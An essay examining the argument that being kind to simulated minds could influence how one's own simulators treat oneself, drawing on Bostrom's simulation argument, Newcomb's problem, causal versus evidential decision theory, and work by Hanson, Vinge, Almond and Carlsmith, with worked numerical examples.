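# Being kind to simulated minds as a way to influence one's own simulators: the argument and its weaknesses

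## Simulated worlds, levels, and choices that serve as evidence

People may one day run computer simulations whose inhabitants have experiences, and they may already live in such a simulation. If both are true, they will have the same power over the minds they simulate that their own simulators have over them. Some writers have concluded that people who treat their simulated minds well would improve their own prospects with their simulators, or would at least have a reason to expect good treatment from them.

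The idea has no standard name or canonical statement. Parts of it appear in a handful of philosophy papers and a larger number of forum posts. Most draw on two older debates, one about how seriously to take the possibility that our world is a simulation, and the other about whether a choice can be worth making for what it indicates as well as for what it causes.

### The simulation argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, did not argue that we live in a simulation. He argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

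1. Almost no civilisation at the human level of technology survives to a "posthuman" stage, at which it has most of the technology that physical law allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of simulations of its own ancestors.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

An ancestor-simulation, in his sense, covers the entire mental history of a species like ours, and the people in it are conscious. He estimated that running one would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, assuming 100 billion people who live 50 years each and whose brains perform 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. Those inputs multiply out to about ten times as much, but the error doesn't matter at this scale. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on designs that engineers can already sketch, might perform 10^42 operations per second. It could simulate all of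 human history in a tiny fraction of a second, and a posthuman civilisation might own a great many such computers.

Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, f_I the fraction of those that take an interest in running ancestor-simulations, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. For every original history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N_I simulated ones. If each history holds about the same number of people, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

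f_sim = f_P × f_I × N_I / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred reaches a posthuman stage (f_P), that one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations (f_I), and that each interested one runs a million (N_I). There are then 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated histories for each original, and f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. Both fractions would have to fall to one in a thousand to bring f_sim down to 50%, and to one in ten thousand to bring it down to 1%. Bostrom thinks that N_I could be far larger than a million, so he concludes that f_sim is close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is very close to 0. The result depends partly on the assumption of equal populations, and Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for the argument in 2011.

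Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from f_sim, which is a fact about a population, to a belief about whether you yourself are simulated. Such a belief is called self-locating because it concerns which observer in the world you are, not what the world is like. Suppose you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and you can't tell from your own experience which group you belong to. Then your credence (your degree of belief) that you live in a simulation should be x. His analogy is a stretch of junk DNA that x% of the population carry and that has no visible effect. Without a gene test, your credence that you carry it should be x%, however much you differ from your neighbours in other ways.

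None of this favours the third proposition over the other two. In 2003 Bostrom suggested spreading one's credence "roughly evenly" over all three, which puts the chance that we live in a simulation at about a third. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) he declines to give a number and says only that there is a "substantial probability". Other writers put more weight on the second proposition. Advanced civilisations might decide that ancestor-simulations are immoral because the people in them suffer, though Bostrom points out that for the proposition to hold on these grounds, nearly all such civilisations would have to reach this view and enforce it. Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* appeals to self-preservation instead. A civilisation that starts its own simulations might overload the computers it unknowingly runs on, or alarm their owners.

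A more basic worry is that everything we know about planet-sized computers comes from observing this world. If this world is a simulation, those observations may be a poor guide to the world containing the real computer. In *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Birch (2012) accuses Bostrom of trusting our physics when he estimates computing power, then supposing that we cannot even tell from our evidence whether we have real hands so that he can apply the indifference principle.

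Bostrom replies by considering two cases. If we live in a simulation, then simulations exist and the third proposition is true. If we do not, our evidence about computing is sound and the original reasoning holds. Birch had already considered a reply of this kind and objected to its first half, since for all we know our simulators needed a computer the size of a galaxy to run just one of us. His objection seems right. The reply works if the third proposition means "we live in a simulation", but the indifference principle needs it to mean "nearly everyone like us lives in a simulation", which does not follow from the existence of one simulated person.

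Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, has a better repair. He asks only what we should expect on the supposition that we do *not* live in a simulation, because on that supposition we can trust our physics. Say that it leaves a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people like us for each original one. The expected ratio is then 10 to 1, and Thomas proves that the odds of living in a simulation are at least that high. The reasoning runs as follows:

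- Give a weight of 1 to being an original person in a world with simulations.
- Being an original person in a world without them gets a weight of 9, since such a world is nine times as likely on the supposition.
- Being a simulated person gets a weight of 100, since there are a hundred of them for each original.

That makes 100 against 10. The result still depends on the reference class, the set of observers one counts as relevantly like oneself. Thomas concedes a tension in choosing this class, because a narrow one may contain few simulated people, while a broad one leaves out evidence that could bear on whether one is simulated. The argument for kindness does not require resolving this difficulty. It requires only a chance of living in a simulation that is large enough to act on, which is much lower than odds of 10 to 1.

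### Levels and the base level

Simulated people who reached the posthuman stage could build computers of their own and run simulations on them, much as a laptop can emulate a second machine that runs its own programs. Worlds may therefore form a chain, and a world's place in it is its level. The simulators live one level up, the minds they simulate live one level down, and the level that nobody simulates is the base level. (Bostrom and Harris both picture the chain the other way up, with the base at the bottom.)

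Thomas gives an example in which people at the base level create 100 simulated worlds, the people in each of those create 100 more, and the process stops there. That makes 10,101 worlds, one of which is the base. If the worlds have similar populations, a person who knew this layout but nothing about his own place in it should put his chance of living at the base level at about one in ten thousand.

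People cannot rule out being simulated by examining their world more carefully. Simulators need not compute every atom. They could fill in microscopic detail only when someone looks through a microscope, and if someone noticed an error, they could edit that person's memory or rewind a few seconds and run the scene again. Simulated people could still get conclusive evidence that they are simulated. Bostrom imagines a window popping up in front of someone with a text announcing that he lives in a simulation, which would settle the matter for him. But no observation could assure people at the base level that they live there, because simulators could stage anything such people might see. People at the base level therefore have to allow for the possibility that they have simulators, even though they have none.

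The chain of simulations cannot go on for ever if the computers at the base level are finite, since they supply the computing power for every world in it. Bostrom suggests that simulators might step in when a simulated civilisation begins to use too much computing power, or end it soon afterwards. Most civilisations would then have simulators but never simulate anybody themselves. This is a problem for the argument for kindness, since these civilisations would never get the chance to be kind to minds one level down.

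### Kindness, and what it assumes about consciousness

Kindness here means treating simulated minds well, as judged by their own experiences and preferences, at some sacrifice to whoever runs them. A simulator who gives them only what he thinks will improve them is not being kind in this sense. A historian makes such a sacrifice if he simulates a past plague but spares the inhabitants the pain, because he loses some of the accuracy he built the simulation for. So does a laboratory that pays for the electricity to keep its simulated people running after an experiment ends.

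All of this assumes that simulated people have experiences. Bostrom assumes substrate-independence, the view that experiences can arise in any material that carries out the right sort of computation, silicon as well as nerve cells. He needs only a weak form of this view, that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, say synapse by synapse. A program that merely behaves like a person could still have no experiences.

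Many people doubt even that. *Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the doubt with a program that simulates a woman's brain atom by atom. Someone could work through the program by hand, with pencils and a huge amount of paper. Eventually the sheets would contain her answer to whether she is conscious, which would be yes. The post's author could not believe her, but later added a note conceding that this was little more than an argument from incredulity.

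The assumption that computations can have experiences matters both for whether we are simulated and for whether we can simulate minds ourselves. We know that we have experiences. So if no computation has any, we do not live in a simulation, and our own computers contain nobody to be kind to. Anyone who reasons only about how simulators will treat them can therefore ignore that possibility, except for the effort they would have wasted on machines that feel nothing. For someone concerned about the simulated minds themselves, doubt is a reason for caution. *The Interests of Digital Minds*, an essay on Bostrom's website, compares it to two pest exterminators who are about to gas a sealed building when one of them hears what may be a knock from inside. Neither can be sure, and it would be reckless to go ahead because of that uncertainty.

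### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Kindness might matter even if no simulator ever looked. Whether that makes sense depends on how one answers a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already guessed your choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone.

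Suppose you treat your choice as evidence about the prediction. If you take one box, the million is 99% likely to be there, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 on average. If you take both, the million is only 1% likely to be there, so taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 on average. Evidential decision theory, the view that you should choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had chosen, therefore recommends taking one box.

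But the predictor has finished, and the million is either in the box or not. Nothing you do now can change the probability p that it is there, so taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so it is the right choice according to causal decision theory, the view that one should choose the act with the best effects.

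A version with two people is closer to the situation of simulators and simulated. Police hold two prisoners in separate cells. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves eight. Each prisoner serves less time by confessing, whatever the other does. Now suppose you are one of the prisoners, and the other thinks so much like you that you are 80% confident he will choose as you do. If you treat your choice as evidence of his, you should expect to serve 2.4 years on average if you stay silent and 4 if you confess, so you should stay silent. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, sides with confession in a case like this. He calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does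 nothing to bring it about. The evidential argument also requires the prisoners to be fairly similar, because with these prison terms it favors silence only if you are more than two-thirds confident that he will choose as you do.

Critics of evidential decision theory have a standard example that makes it look like superstition. In it, smoking is harmless, but a single gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Quitting would be evidence that you lack the gene but wouldn't change whether you have it, yet evidential decision theory seems to recommend quitting. Its defenders reply that in Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always get a million dollars. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational people. Some prefer updateless reasoning, which means choosing the policy that looked best before you learned your own position and keeping to it afterwards.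 Wolfgang Schwarz reports in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* that philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years with "no consensus in sight".

### The moral claim and the prudential claim

A simple case for kindness needs none of this decision theory. It is the moral claim that you should treat the minds you simulate as you would want simulators to treat you, even if your own simulators turn out to be cruel or you have none. This claim depends on the simulated minds having experiences that matter, but not on any prediction about what anyone one level up will do, so it would be unaffected if every argument about simulators failed.

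The prudential claim is that kindness to simulated minds is also in one's own interest, because it bears on how one's simulators will behave. This is the more doubtful of the two claims, and Bostrom draws only modest practical lessons from the simulation argument. In his FAQ he recommends being kind to other people and animals, but he lists this alongside brushing one's teeth and getting enough sleep, as something we should do whether or not we live in a simulation.

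The prudential claim comes in three versions. In the causal version, simulators watch how we treat the minds in our power and reward us for treating them well. Bostrom briefly raised this possibility in 2003. In the evidential version, our kindness is evidence that our simulators also chose kindness, because they once faced much the same choice. This version doesn't require anyone to be watching. In the third version, acausal trade, two parties cooperate without any contact, each benefiting the other because it predicts that the other does the same.

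## Kindness rewarded by simulators who are watching

The causal version of the argument needs only ordinary causal decision theory, because if simulators watch us and reward kindness, being kind causes the reward. Bostrom sketched the idea in one paragraph near the end of his 2003 paper, while drawing loose analogies between simulators and gods. Like gods, simulators made the world we see, can watch everything in it and can break its physical laws. But unless they live at the base level, they have simulators of their own, who could punish them.

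Nobody can be sure of living at the base level, so everyone has to allow that simulators one level up might reward or punish them, perhaps by moral standards and perhaps in an afterlife. Even people at the base level therefore have a reason to behave well. Bostrom adds that this gives everyone else a further reason to do so, "and so on, in a truly virtuous circle".

He claimed only that one "might" get a universal ethical imperative this way, and he was writing about ethical behaviour in general. To get from there to kindness towards simulated minds, the argument needs four premises:

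1. We may be living in a simulation.
2. Our simulators observe what we do and can act on it.
3. They reward kindness to simulated minds in particular.
4. The reward, weighted by its probability, outweighs the cost of being kind.

The first premise rests on the simulation argument. As for the second, Bostrom supposes that posthuman simulators could keep track of what every simulated person believes, but that doesn't mean they would pay attention. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) estimates that if large simulations with conscious inhabitants become feasible, there is about a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale without believing that anyone inside is conscious. Such simulators might record everything their simulated people did, but it would never occur to them to reward anyone.

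Other simulators might hold back because the purpose of their simulation may require them not to interfere, as Bostrom (2024) points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft about the norms that very advanced beings might share. This restriction could lapse later, so they might still reward people after their simulated lives had ended. That would leave the experiment undisturbed, but nobody inside the simulation would ever see anyone receive a reward.

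### Why the base level must not know its position

Suppose every civilisation knew its level in the chain of simulations. People at the base level would know that nobody could reward them, so they would have no self-interested reason to be kind or to reward kindness in others. People one level down would realise this and expect nothing from their simulators, so they would have no self-interested reason to be kind either. The people they simulate could reason the same way, and so on down the chain, so nobody at any level would have a self-interested reason to be kind.

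The economics paper *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) studies how uncertainty can stop this sort of unravelling. In its model, people decide one after another whether to pay 1 into a common pot. The organisers multiply the total by some factor and share it equally among everyone, whether they paid or not. With ten people and a factor of 2.5, each payment returns only 0.25 to the person who makes it, so paying makes sense only if it persuades others to pay.

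Now suppose each person sees what the previous two did, and everyone follows the rule of paying unless they see a refusal. If everyone pays, each gets 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. If the person in position t refuses, everyone after him refuses too, and he gets 0.25 for each of the t − 1 people who paid before him. That is nothing for the first person and 2.25 for the last. Anyone who knew he was in one of the last three positions would do better to refuse. The people before him would foresee this, so nobody would pay.

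But suppose he knows only that the two people before him paid. He could be in any position from third to tenth, so he should expect that 5.5 people have already paid. Refusing is then worth 0.25 × 5.5 = 1.375, which is less than 1.5, so he pays, and so does everyone else. With these numbers, the factor has to be at least 2.22 for anyone to pay. Gallice and Monzón also show that if people get hints about their position, cooperation is still possible but requires a higher factor.

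People at the base level are like the last person in line, because nobody sees what they do. If they knew they were at the base level, they would have no prudential reason to be kind. But in the chain of 10,101 worlds described earlier, they would put their chance of being there at only about one in ten thousand, so they would act as though they almost certainly had simulators. Evidence that they were near the base would weaken their reason to be kind, much as hints about position do in the model.

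People follow such reasoning only some of the time. In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2023), 96 students played a version of the game for money in groups of four. About a quarter behaved as the theory predicts. Most of the others paid if they saw that someone else had paid, a few paid regardless, and only a small minority never paid. This kind of conditional cooperation would be hard to sustain in a chain of simulations, because people can't see how their simulators behave.

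*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a setting that involves actual simulations. Two computer programs are about to play the prisoner's dilemma, and a device first shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. A single simulation wouldn't lead them to cooperate, because programs that have just watched it know they are the real ones, and each does better by confessing. The device therefore runs further simulations inside the first, with a 1% chance of stopping at each step. Every pair of programs, real or simulated, sees the results of any simulations below it and cannot tell whether another pair is watching.

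Suppose that both programs stay silent unless they see a confession in some simulation below. With the prison terms used earlier, staying silent leads to a one-year sentence. A program that confesses has only a 1% chance of being real, in which case it goes free. Otherwise, the programs above see the confession and confess too, and the real ones get five years. The expected sentence for confessing is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 years, so a program trying to minimize its real counterpart's sentence should stay silent. This argument relies on what the other side observes, so it does not depend on any disputed view about Newcomb's problem.

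This setting is easier than ours in two ways. First, the simulated programs care only about what happens to their real counterparts, whereas simulated people would want something for themselves and would have to get it from strangers. Second, the programs know exactly who is watching and what the watchers will do. Kovarik and colleagues say their question is "entirely unlike" the question of whether humans live in a simulation, because their programs are unsure only about where they are. If we learned that we had simulators, we would still not know who they were or why they had made us.

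### Two stable outcomes

Not knowing our level tells us only that there may be simulators, and the causal version also needs enough of them to reward kindness. Let s be our credence that we live in a simulation, q the chance that our simulators reward kindness if we have any, R the value of the reward and C the cost of being kind. Kindness pays if

s × q × R > C

If our credence that we are simulated is s = 0.5, the reward for kindness is R = 100, and being kind means giving up C = 10, then the expected reward is 50 × q, where q is the share of simulators who reward kindness. Kindness is worthwhile only if q is above 20%. The expected reward is 15 if 30% of simulators reward kindness, but only 5 if 10% do. With a credence of one third, which is roughly what Bostrom suggested in 2003, the required share rises to 30%. With a credence of one in ten, kindness would only break even if every simulator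 rewarded it.

Suppose that civilisations which find kindness worthwhile also reward it in the minds they simulate. If they all expect more than a fifth of simulators to reward kindness, they will all be kind and reward it, which makes their expectation correct. Each can then expect to gain 50 by giving up 10, so none has a reason to stop. If they all expect less than a fifth, none will be kind or reward kindness, and any civilisation that is kind anyway gives up 10 and gains nothing. Both outcomes are stable, and the first is Bostrom's virtuous circle.

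Some simulators might reward kindness for moral reasons, whether or not it pays. If 5% of them do, then 5% of simulators reward kindness in the bad outcome, instead of none. If 25% do, the bad outcome disappears, because kindness is then worthwhile for everyone else too. Other simulators might never reward kindness, whatever they expected, and if they make up more than 80% of simulators, the good outcome is impossible.

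Uncertainty about one's level can keep an existing practice from unravelling, but it can't get the practice started. The same is true of the simulated programs in Kovarik and colleagues' setting, which they prove is strategically equivalent to a prisoner's dilemma repeated without the players knowing which round will be the last. Mutual confession is still an equilibrium in that game, meaning that neither player can gain by departing from it alone. People who play a repeated game can watch the early rounds and adjust, but a civilisation in a chain of simulations has to guess what its simulators do, and a pessimistic guess is as self-fulfilling as an optimistic one.

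I have so far ignored the effort and resources that rewards require. A simulator who treats all his simulated people equally well gives them no incentive to be kind, because the cruel ones do just as well. He has to treat the kind ones better, which means monitoring everyone, judging who is kind and providing the reward. He also has to let his simulated people run simulations of their own, which Bostrom thought might take a prohibitive amount of computing power.

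The reward comes after the kindness has already happened, so a self-interested simulator would rather keep his resources. He has a reason to give the reward only if his own simulators reward him for doing so. The rule would have to be something like "reward those who are kind and who also follow this rule". If a simulator gives up 15 by following it, on top of the 10 he gives up by being kind, the total is 25, and the share of simulators who must follow the rule rises from a fifth to a half.

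Each civilisation also receives at most one reward but may have to give many. Suppose it runs 100 simulated worlds, all of them kind. Even if every simulator followed the rule, the civilisation could expect to receive only 50. Kindness uses 10 of that, leaving at most 0.4 per world for a reward worth 100 to its recipients. That might be possible if computing power is abundant, since an extra century of pleasant life might use almost none of it. It would be harder further down the chain, because all the worlds share the same computers at the base level.

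Under a rule of this form, simulators could just as well reward obedience or cruelty as kindness, along with the willingness to pass the rule on. Kovarik and colleagues find a similar range of outcomes in their setting, including some in which one program extorts the other, for example by requiring it to stay silent while the extorter confesses whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. They expect such outcomes to be rare in practice, because people would have to agree to use the device and would refuse if they expected to lose by it. That reason doesn't apply to simulated people, who can't refuse.

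### What simulators might want instead

The economist Robin Hanson read a draft of Bostrom's paper and drew quite different advice from it. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (Hanson, 2001), he predicted what sort of simulations our descendants would make, mainly by analogy with the ones people make today. Some would serve historians, but perhaps the vast majority would be entertainment.

His main example is a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, ordered by someone in the future who wants to attend. It might last one night and contain only the people in the building. If the person who ordered it got bored, it might end early, and if he went out into the street, the simulators might erase the guests to make room for passers-by. A simulated guest who understood this would try to keep everyone entertained and stop people from leaving. The guest would have little reason to save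 for retirement, which he would never reach, or to help the poor in Ethiopia, which would not be part of the simulation.

Nobody knows anything that specific about their own situation, but Hanson thinks that some advice holds across many possible simulations. If most simulations stop long before the end of history, you should live more for today. If many of the people around you are crude programs with no experiences, you should care less about how your actions affect others. You should also be entertaining, and keep any famous people near you happy, since one of them might be a visitor. He also considers simulators who play "a moral God" and reward praiseworthy lives, but you would have to work out what morality is common among people willing to play God, and he doubts that they would value humility much.

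All of this weakens the third premise. Simulators who want drama might find a tyrant with a million simulated subjects more interesting than an administrator who keeps his simulated people comfortable. Historians want accuracy, and Hanson suggests that simulators will prefer worlds that resemble their own recorded past. If their ancestors treated the first simulated minds badly, unusual kindness from us would make our world a less accurate copy. Many other simulators may want nothing from us. Simulators who save computing power by leaving out Ethiopia might also leave out the inner lives of the minds we think we are simulating, in which case our kindness would not help anyone.

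Suppose that simulators' demands conflict, so that some reward kindness with a gain of 100 and others punish it with a loss of 100, perhaps by shutting down a world that has become dull. With the other numbers as before, kindness is worthwhile only if the share of simulators who reward it exceeds the share who punish it by more than 20 percentage points. If 30% reward kindness and 15% punish it, the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.15) × 100 = 7.5, which is less than the 10 given up by being kind. Kindness would then not be worthwhile, even though twice as many simulators favour it as oppose it. The larger the share of simulators who don't care either way, the harder it is for the gap to exceed 20 points.

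### Is kindness the likelier demand?

A natural reply is that unknown simulators are more likely to want kindness than cruelty. In his FAQ, Bostrom calls Hanson's considerations "quite weak" and says that other considerations partly counterbalance or outweigh them. He also thinks it conceivable that simulators reward people according to familiar moral or religious norms. He says this idea gains "a little bit of credibility" from the possibility that the simulators are descended from humans who recognised those norms.

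I think this reply gets the direction right, since more simulators would probably reward kindness than punish it. Few moral codes praise cruelty for its own sake, so simulators who judge us morally will mostly favour kindness. The other motives don't consistently oppose it. A historian who wants accuracy will want kindness wherever his records contain it, and an audience that likes drama may enjoy a rescue as much as a massacre. Hanson lists heroism among the things that might please simulators, and says that even martyrdom might help if it makes your story compelling.

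A simulator benefits from drama or accuracy in his simulation, but when we are kind to the minds we simulate, the benefit goes to them. He will reward this kindness only if he cares about those minds or about our character. The people who care most about simulated minds may also be the least willing to run simulations, since some of the inhabitants would suffer. If they abstain, the remaining simulators will on average care less about such minds than their civilisation as a whole does.

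Simulators with ordinary moral views might also reward something broader than the third premise requires. They might judge us by how we treat our neighbours or animals and pay no special attention to our computers, so we could earn the reward without doing anything for simulated minds. In his later draft, Bostrom admits that we often don't know what the norms of more powerful beings would require of us. He adds that such beings might examine how we reached a decision as well as what we decided, and that "game theory may be morally suspect". Simulators who can read minds would know whether someone was kind only because he hoped for a reward, and some might not count that kindness.

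The argument is much stronger when kindness requires little sacrifice. If the sacrifice were 1 instead of 10, a gap of 2 percentage points would be enough, and simulators who reward kindness could plausibly outnumber those who punish it by that much. The argument supports a large sacrifice only if we are far more confident about what simulators want or the reward is far larger. An endless afterlife would outweigh almost any sacrifice, but then the argument depends on how much weight to give tiny probabilities of enormous rewards. Simulators could remove much of the guesswork by announcing what they reward, as someone running a deliberate test might do, but we have received no such announcement.

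## One's own kindness as evidence of the simulators' kindness

The evidential version of the argument doesn't require our simulators to watch us or reward us. If they once faced much the same choice that we may face, learning that we are kind to simulated minds would be evidence that they chose to be kind to us.

### The Meta-Golden Rule

Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) hints at this idea. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, worried that superhuman machines might treat us as we treat animals. He mentioned in passing a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to the statistician I. J. Good: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

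The ordinary Golden Rule has an obvious benefit among equals, since the neighbour you help this year may help you next year. Under Good's rule, the people you help may have nothing to give you, and the people you hope will help you owe you nothing. Vinge called it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea" and said that most of his friends did not believe it, because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". But he added that if we could follow the rule, "that might say something about the plausibility of such kindness in this universe". He did not develop the remark, but it comes close to the evidential version, because he treats our own kindness to weaker beings as a sign of how stronger beings might behave.

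It is unclear where Good stated the rule. In a note to the essay, Vinge said he clearly remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asked readers for help. The rule isn't in Good's (1962) essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a natural place to look because it suggests that machines might feel pleasure and pain. If anyone has since found the source, the discovery is not widely known.

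Vinge's note also mentions "metalaw", an idea about dealing with extraterrestrials. According to Time magazine, the lawyer Andrew Haley told an astronautical congress in Rome that we should treat alien beings as *they* desire to be treated, since they may not want what we would want. This rule describes what good treatment consists of and fits the definition of kindness used here, but following it brings no more reward than following Good's rule does.

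### Almond's argument

Paul Almond, who published essays on minds and computation on his own website, gave an argument that would supply the payoff. He started from evidential decision theory. When a civilisation decides to do something, its decision is evidence that similar civilisations decide likewise, and Almond called this "meta-causing" them to do it. Those similar civilisations might include the one that simulates ours, especially if its people modelled our world on their own. So if we create simulated worlds in which certain things happen to the inhabitants, we may be meta-causing our simulators to make those things happen to us. Almond concluded that we have a reason to be kind to the inhabitants of any worlds we simulate. (He applied the same reasoning to the decision whether to run simulations at all, which might change our chance of living in one. The calculations below hold that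 chance fixed.)

Meta-causing is not a kind of causing. Our simulators may have decided how to treat us before our world existed, and they may never learn what we do. If they treat us well, they are returning our kindness only in a very strange sense.

In comments on the forum LessWrong, Paul Almond suggested a less mysterious way to talk about choices. When you pick up a glass, you could say you are "finding out" that you were predisposed to pick it up. On this view, a civilisation that chooses kindness finds out something about itself, and therefore about similar civilisations.

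Almond also described an experiment that might recreate Newcomb's problem in a laboratory. The subject has two buttons, one to open a single box and one to open both, and the boxes exist only as numbers in a computer. A message warns him that he must choose soon. While he waits, the computer reads his brainwaves to predict his choice and fills the boxes accordingly. It then displays an instruction to press a button at once. If the decision forms in his brain before he is aware of it, the computer could predict his choice fairly well without simulating him. Almond did not know how accurate such a machine could be. But a subject who pressed the button for one box would discover a predisposition that the computer had already detected, and he could expect to find the money there.

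### Premises and numbers

The argument for kindness has five premises:

1. We may be living in a simulation.
2. Our simulators had to decide whether to be kind to the minds they simulate, in circumstances like ours.
3. Our own decision is therefore evidence of what they decided.
4. An act can be worth doing for what it indicates, even if it does nothing to bring that about.
5. The expected benefit is greater than the cost of being kind.

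Let s be our credence that we live in a simulation, V the amount by which our lives go better under kind simulators than under unkind ones, and c the cost of being kind. The vertical bar below means "given that". If we are kind, we can expect s × P(kind simulators | we are kind) × V, minus the cost c. If we are not, we can expect s × P(kind simulators | we are not) × V and pay nothing. Subtracting one from the other gives

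gain = s × [P(kind simulators | we are kind) − P(kind simulators | we are not)] × V − c

Suppose s = 0.3, V = 1,000 and c = 5. Suppose also that we would put the chance that our simulators, if we have any, are kind at 41% if we learned that we were kind, and at 39% if we learned that we were not. Kindness is then worth 0.3 × 0.41 × 1,000 − 5 = 118, and unkindness is worth 0.3 × 0.39 × 1,000 = 117, so the gain from being kind is 1. If the two chances were 40.5% and 39.5%, the difference would be one percentage point and the gain would be 3 − 5 = −2. Kindness breaks even at a difference of about 1.7 percentage points.

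Only the difference between the two chances matters. A pessimist who thinks nearly all simulators are cruel, and who would raise their estimate of the chance that ours are kind from 3% to 5% on learning that we are kind, has exactly as much reason to be kind as an optimist who would raise theirs from 88% to 90%. In the causal version, the pessimist has less reason to be kind than the optimist.

These numbers apply when V is 200 times the cost. If V were only 100, the difference would have to be nearly 17 points. V must also exclude what we already know about how our lives are going, because a choice can't give us new evidence about something we have already observed. Whether even one point is realistic depends on how much simulators resemble us.

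### What the evidential version avoids

This version avoids several difficulties with the causal version. Simulators can be kind without monitoring anyone, telling kind people from cruel ones, or setting aside resources for rewards. For instance, they can design a world whose inhabitants suffer little.

The problem of self-fulfilling pessimism also becomes less serious, because an evidential reasoner does not take the behaviour of other civilisations as given when she decides. If she decides to be kind, she should become more confident that similar civilisations are kind too. A large enough increase in confidence gives her a reason to be kind even if she had expected no kindness from them.

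Uncertainty about one's level still matters. People who knew they lived at the base level would have s = 0 and nothing to gain. People who knew they were one level down would realise that their simulators had faced a different decision, with no prudential reason for kindness, so their own kindness would be weaker evidence about their simulators. If nobody knows their level, people at every level face much the same decision, as the second premise requires.

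People who care about strangers have a further reason to be kind to simulated minds, which applies even if no one is simulating us. Suppose a thousand other civilisations run simulations, and our being kind would raise our estimate of the chance that each of them is kind by two percentage points. We should then expect 20 more of them to be kind if we are. For an evidential decision theorist who cares about the minds those civilisations simulate, that may matter far more than her own prospects. But this is a moral reason for kindness, and the prudential claim still depends on what our own simulators are like.

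### The causal theorist's answer

A causal decision theorist would accept the calculations about evidence but reject the fourth premise. On this view, our simulators are either kind or unkind, and nothing we do now will change that. If p is the chance that they are kind, being kind is worth s × p × V − c and being unkind is worth s × p × V. With p = 0.4 and the other numbers as before, being kind is worth 115 and being unkind is worth 120. The difference is always c, which is 5 here, whatever p is.

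The philosopher Joe Carlsmith rejects causal decision theory, but in *Can you control the past?* he borrows a thought experiment that shows its appeal. You face Newcomb's two boxes with a friend who can see inside the opaque one. Whether that box is full or empty, your friend would tell you that taking both will leave you richer. You know this before you ask, so doing anything else seems perverse. A friend one level up who knew our simulators' character would likewise tell us to keep the 5. If the simulators are kind, we will benefit from their kindness anyway, and if they are cruel, we would give up the 5 for nothing.

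A causal theorist might try to turn herself into someone who is kind in such cases. People who expect to meet predictors have a causal reason to become one-boxers, because the change will influence any prediction made afterwards. But a reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay points out that an agent who changed herself for this reason would still take both boxes if the predictor had acted before the change, even if it had foreseen the change. If our simulators decided how to treat us before our history began, resolving to be kind now cannot influence them.

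### The deterministic twins

Carlsmith's main case against this way of reasoning is a prisoner's dilemma between identical computer programs. In it, you are an AI system that wants money only for itself, and you run deterministically, so the same inputs always produce the same behaviour. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and show you both the same room with the same whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself.

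A causal theorist takes the thousand. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that her copy will send the million, she values taking the thousand at 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000. But unless one malfunctions, the two programs will do the same thing, so she will get a million if she sends the million and a thousand if she takes the thousand. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong amount to expect from sending the million. He adds that she can get any words she wants onto her copy's whiteboard by writing them on hers. No signal passes between the rooms, yet he thinks she controls what her copy writes in every sense that should matter to someone deciding what to do.

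The two selfish programs end up with a thousand dollars each, when they could each have had a million. A causal theorist can't blame this on a predictor who chose to reward irrational people, as they can in Newcomb's problem, because here nobody is predicting anything or rewarding irrationality.

Our simulators are not our copies, so the case supports kindness only if the reasoning survives when the copying is imperfect. Carlsmith thinks it does. The copying process might make small errors, your copy might wear a red hat while you wear a blue one, or the authorities might even have given it different goals. As long as your choices remain correlated, he says, you should take the correlation into account. With these payoffs, even a very weak correlation is enough. An evidential theorist should send the million if doing so raises the chance that her copy does the same by more than 0.1 percentage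 points, since 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Similarly, simulators whose minds differ from ours would only have to settle this one question by similar reasoning, much as two people who would draw different pictures can solve a sum the same way.

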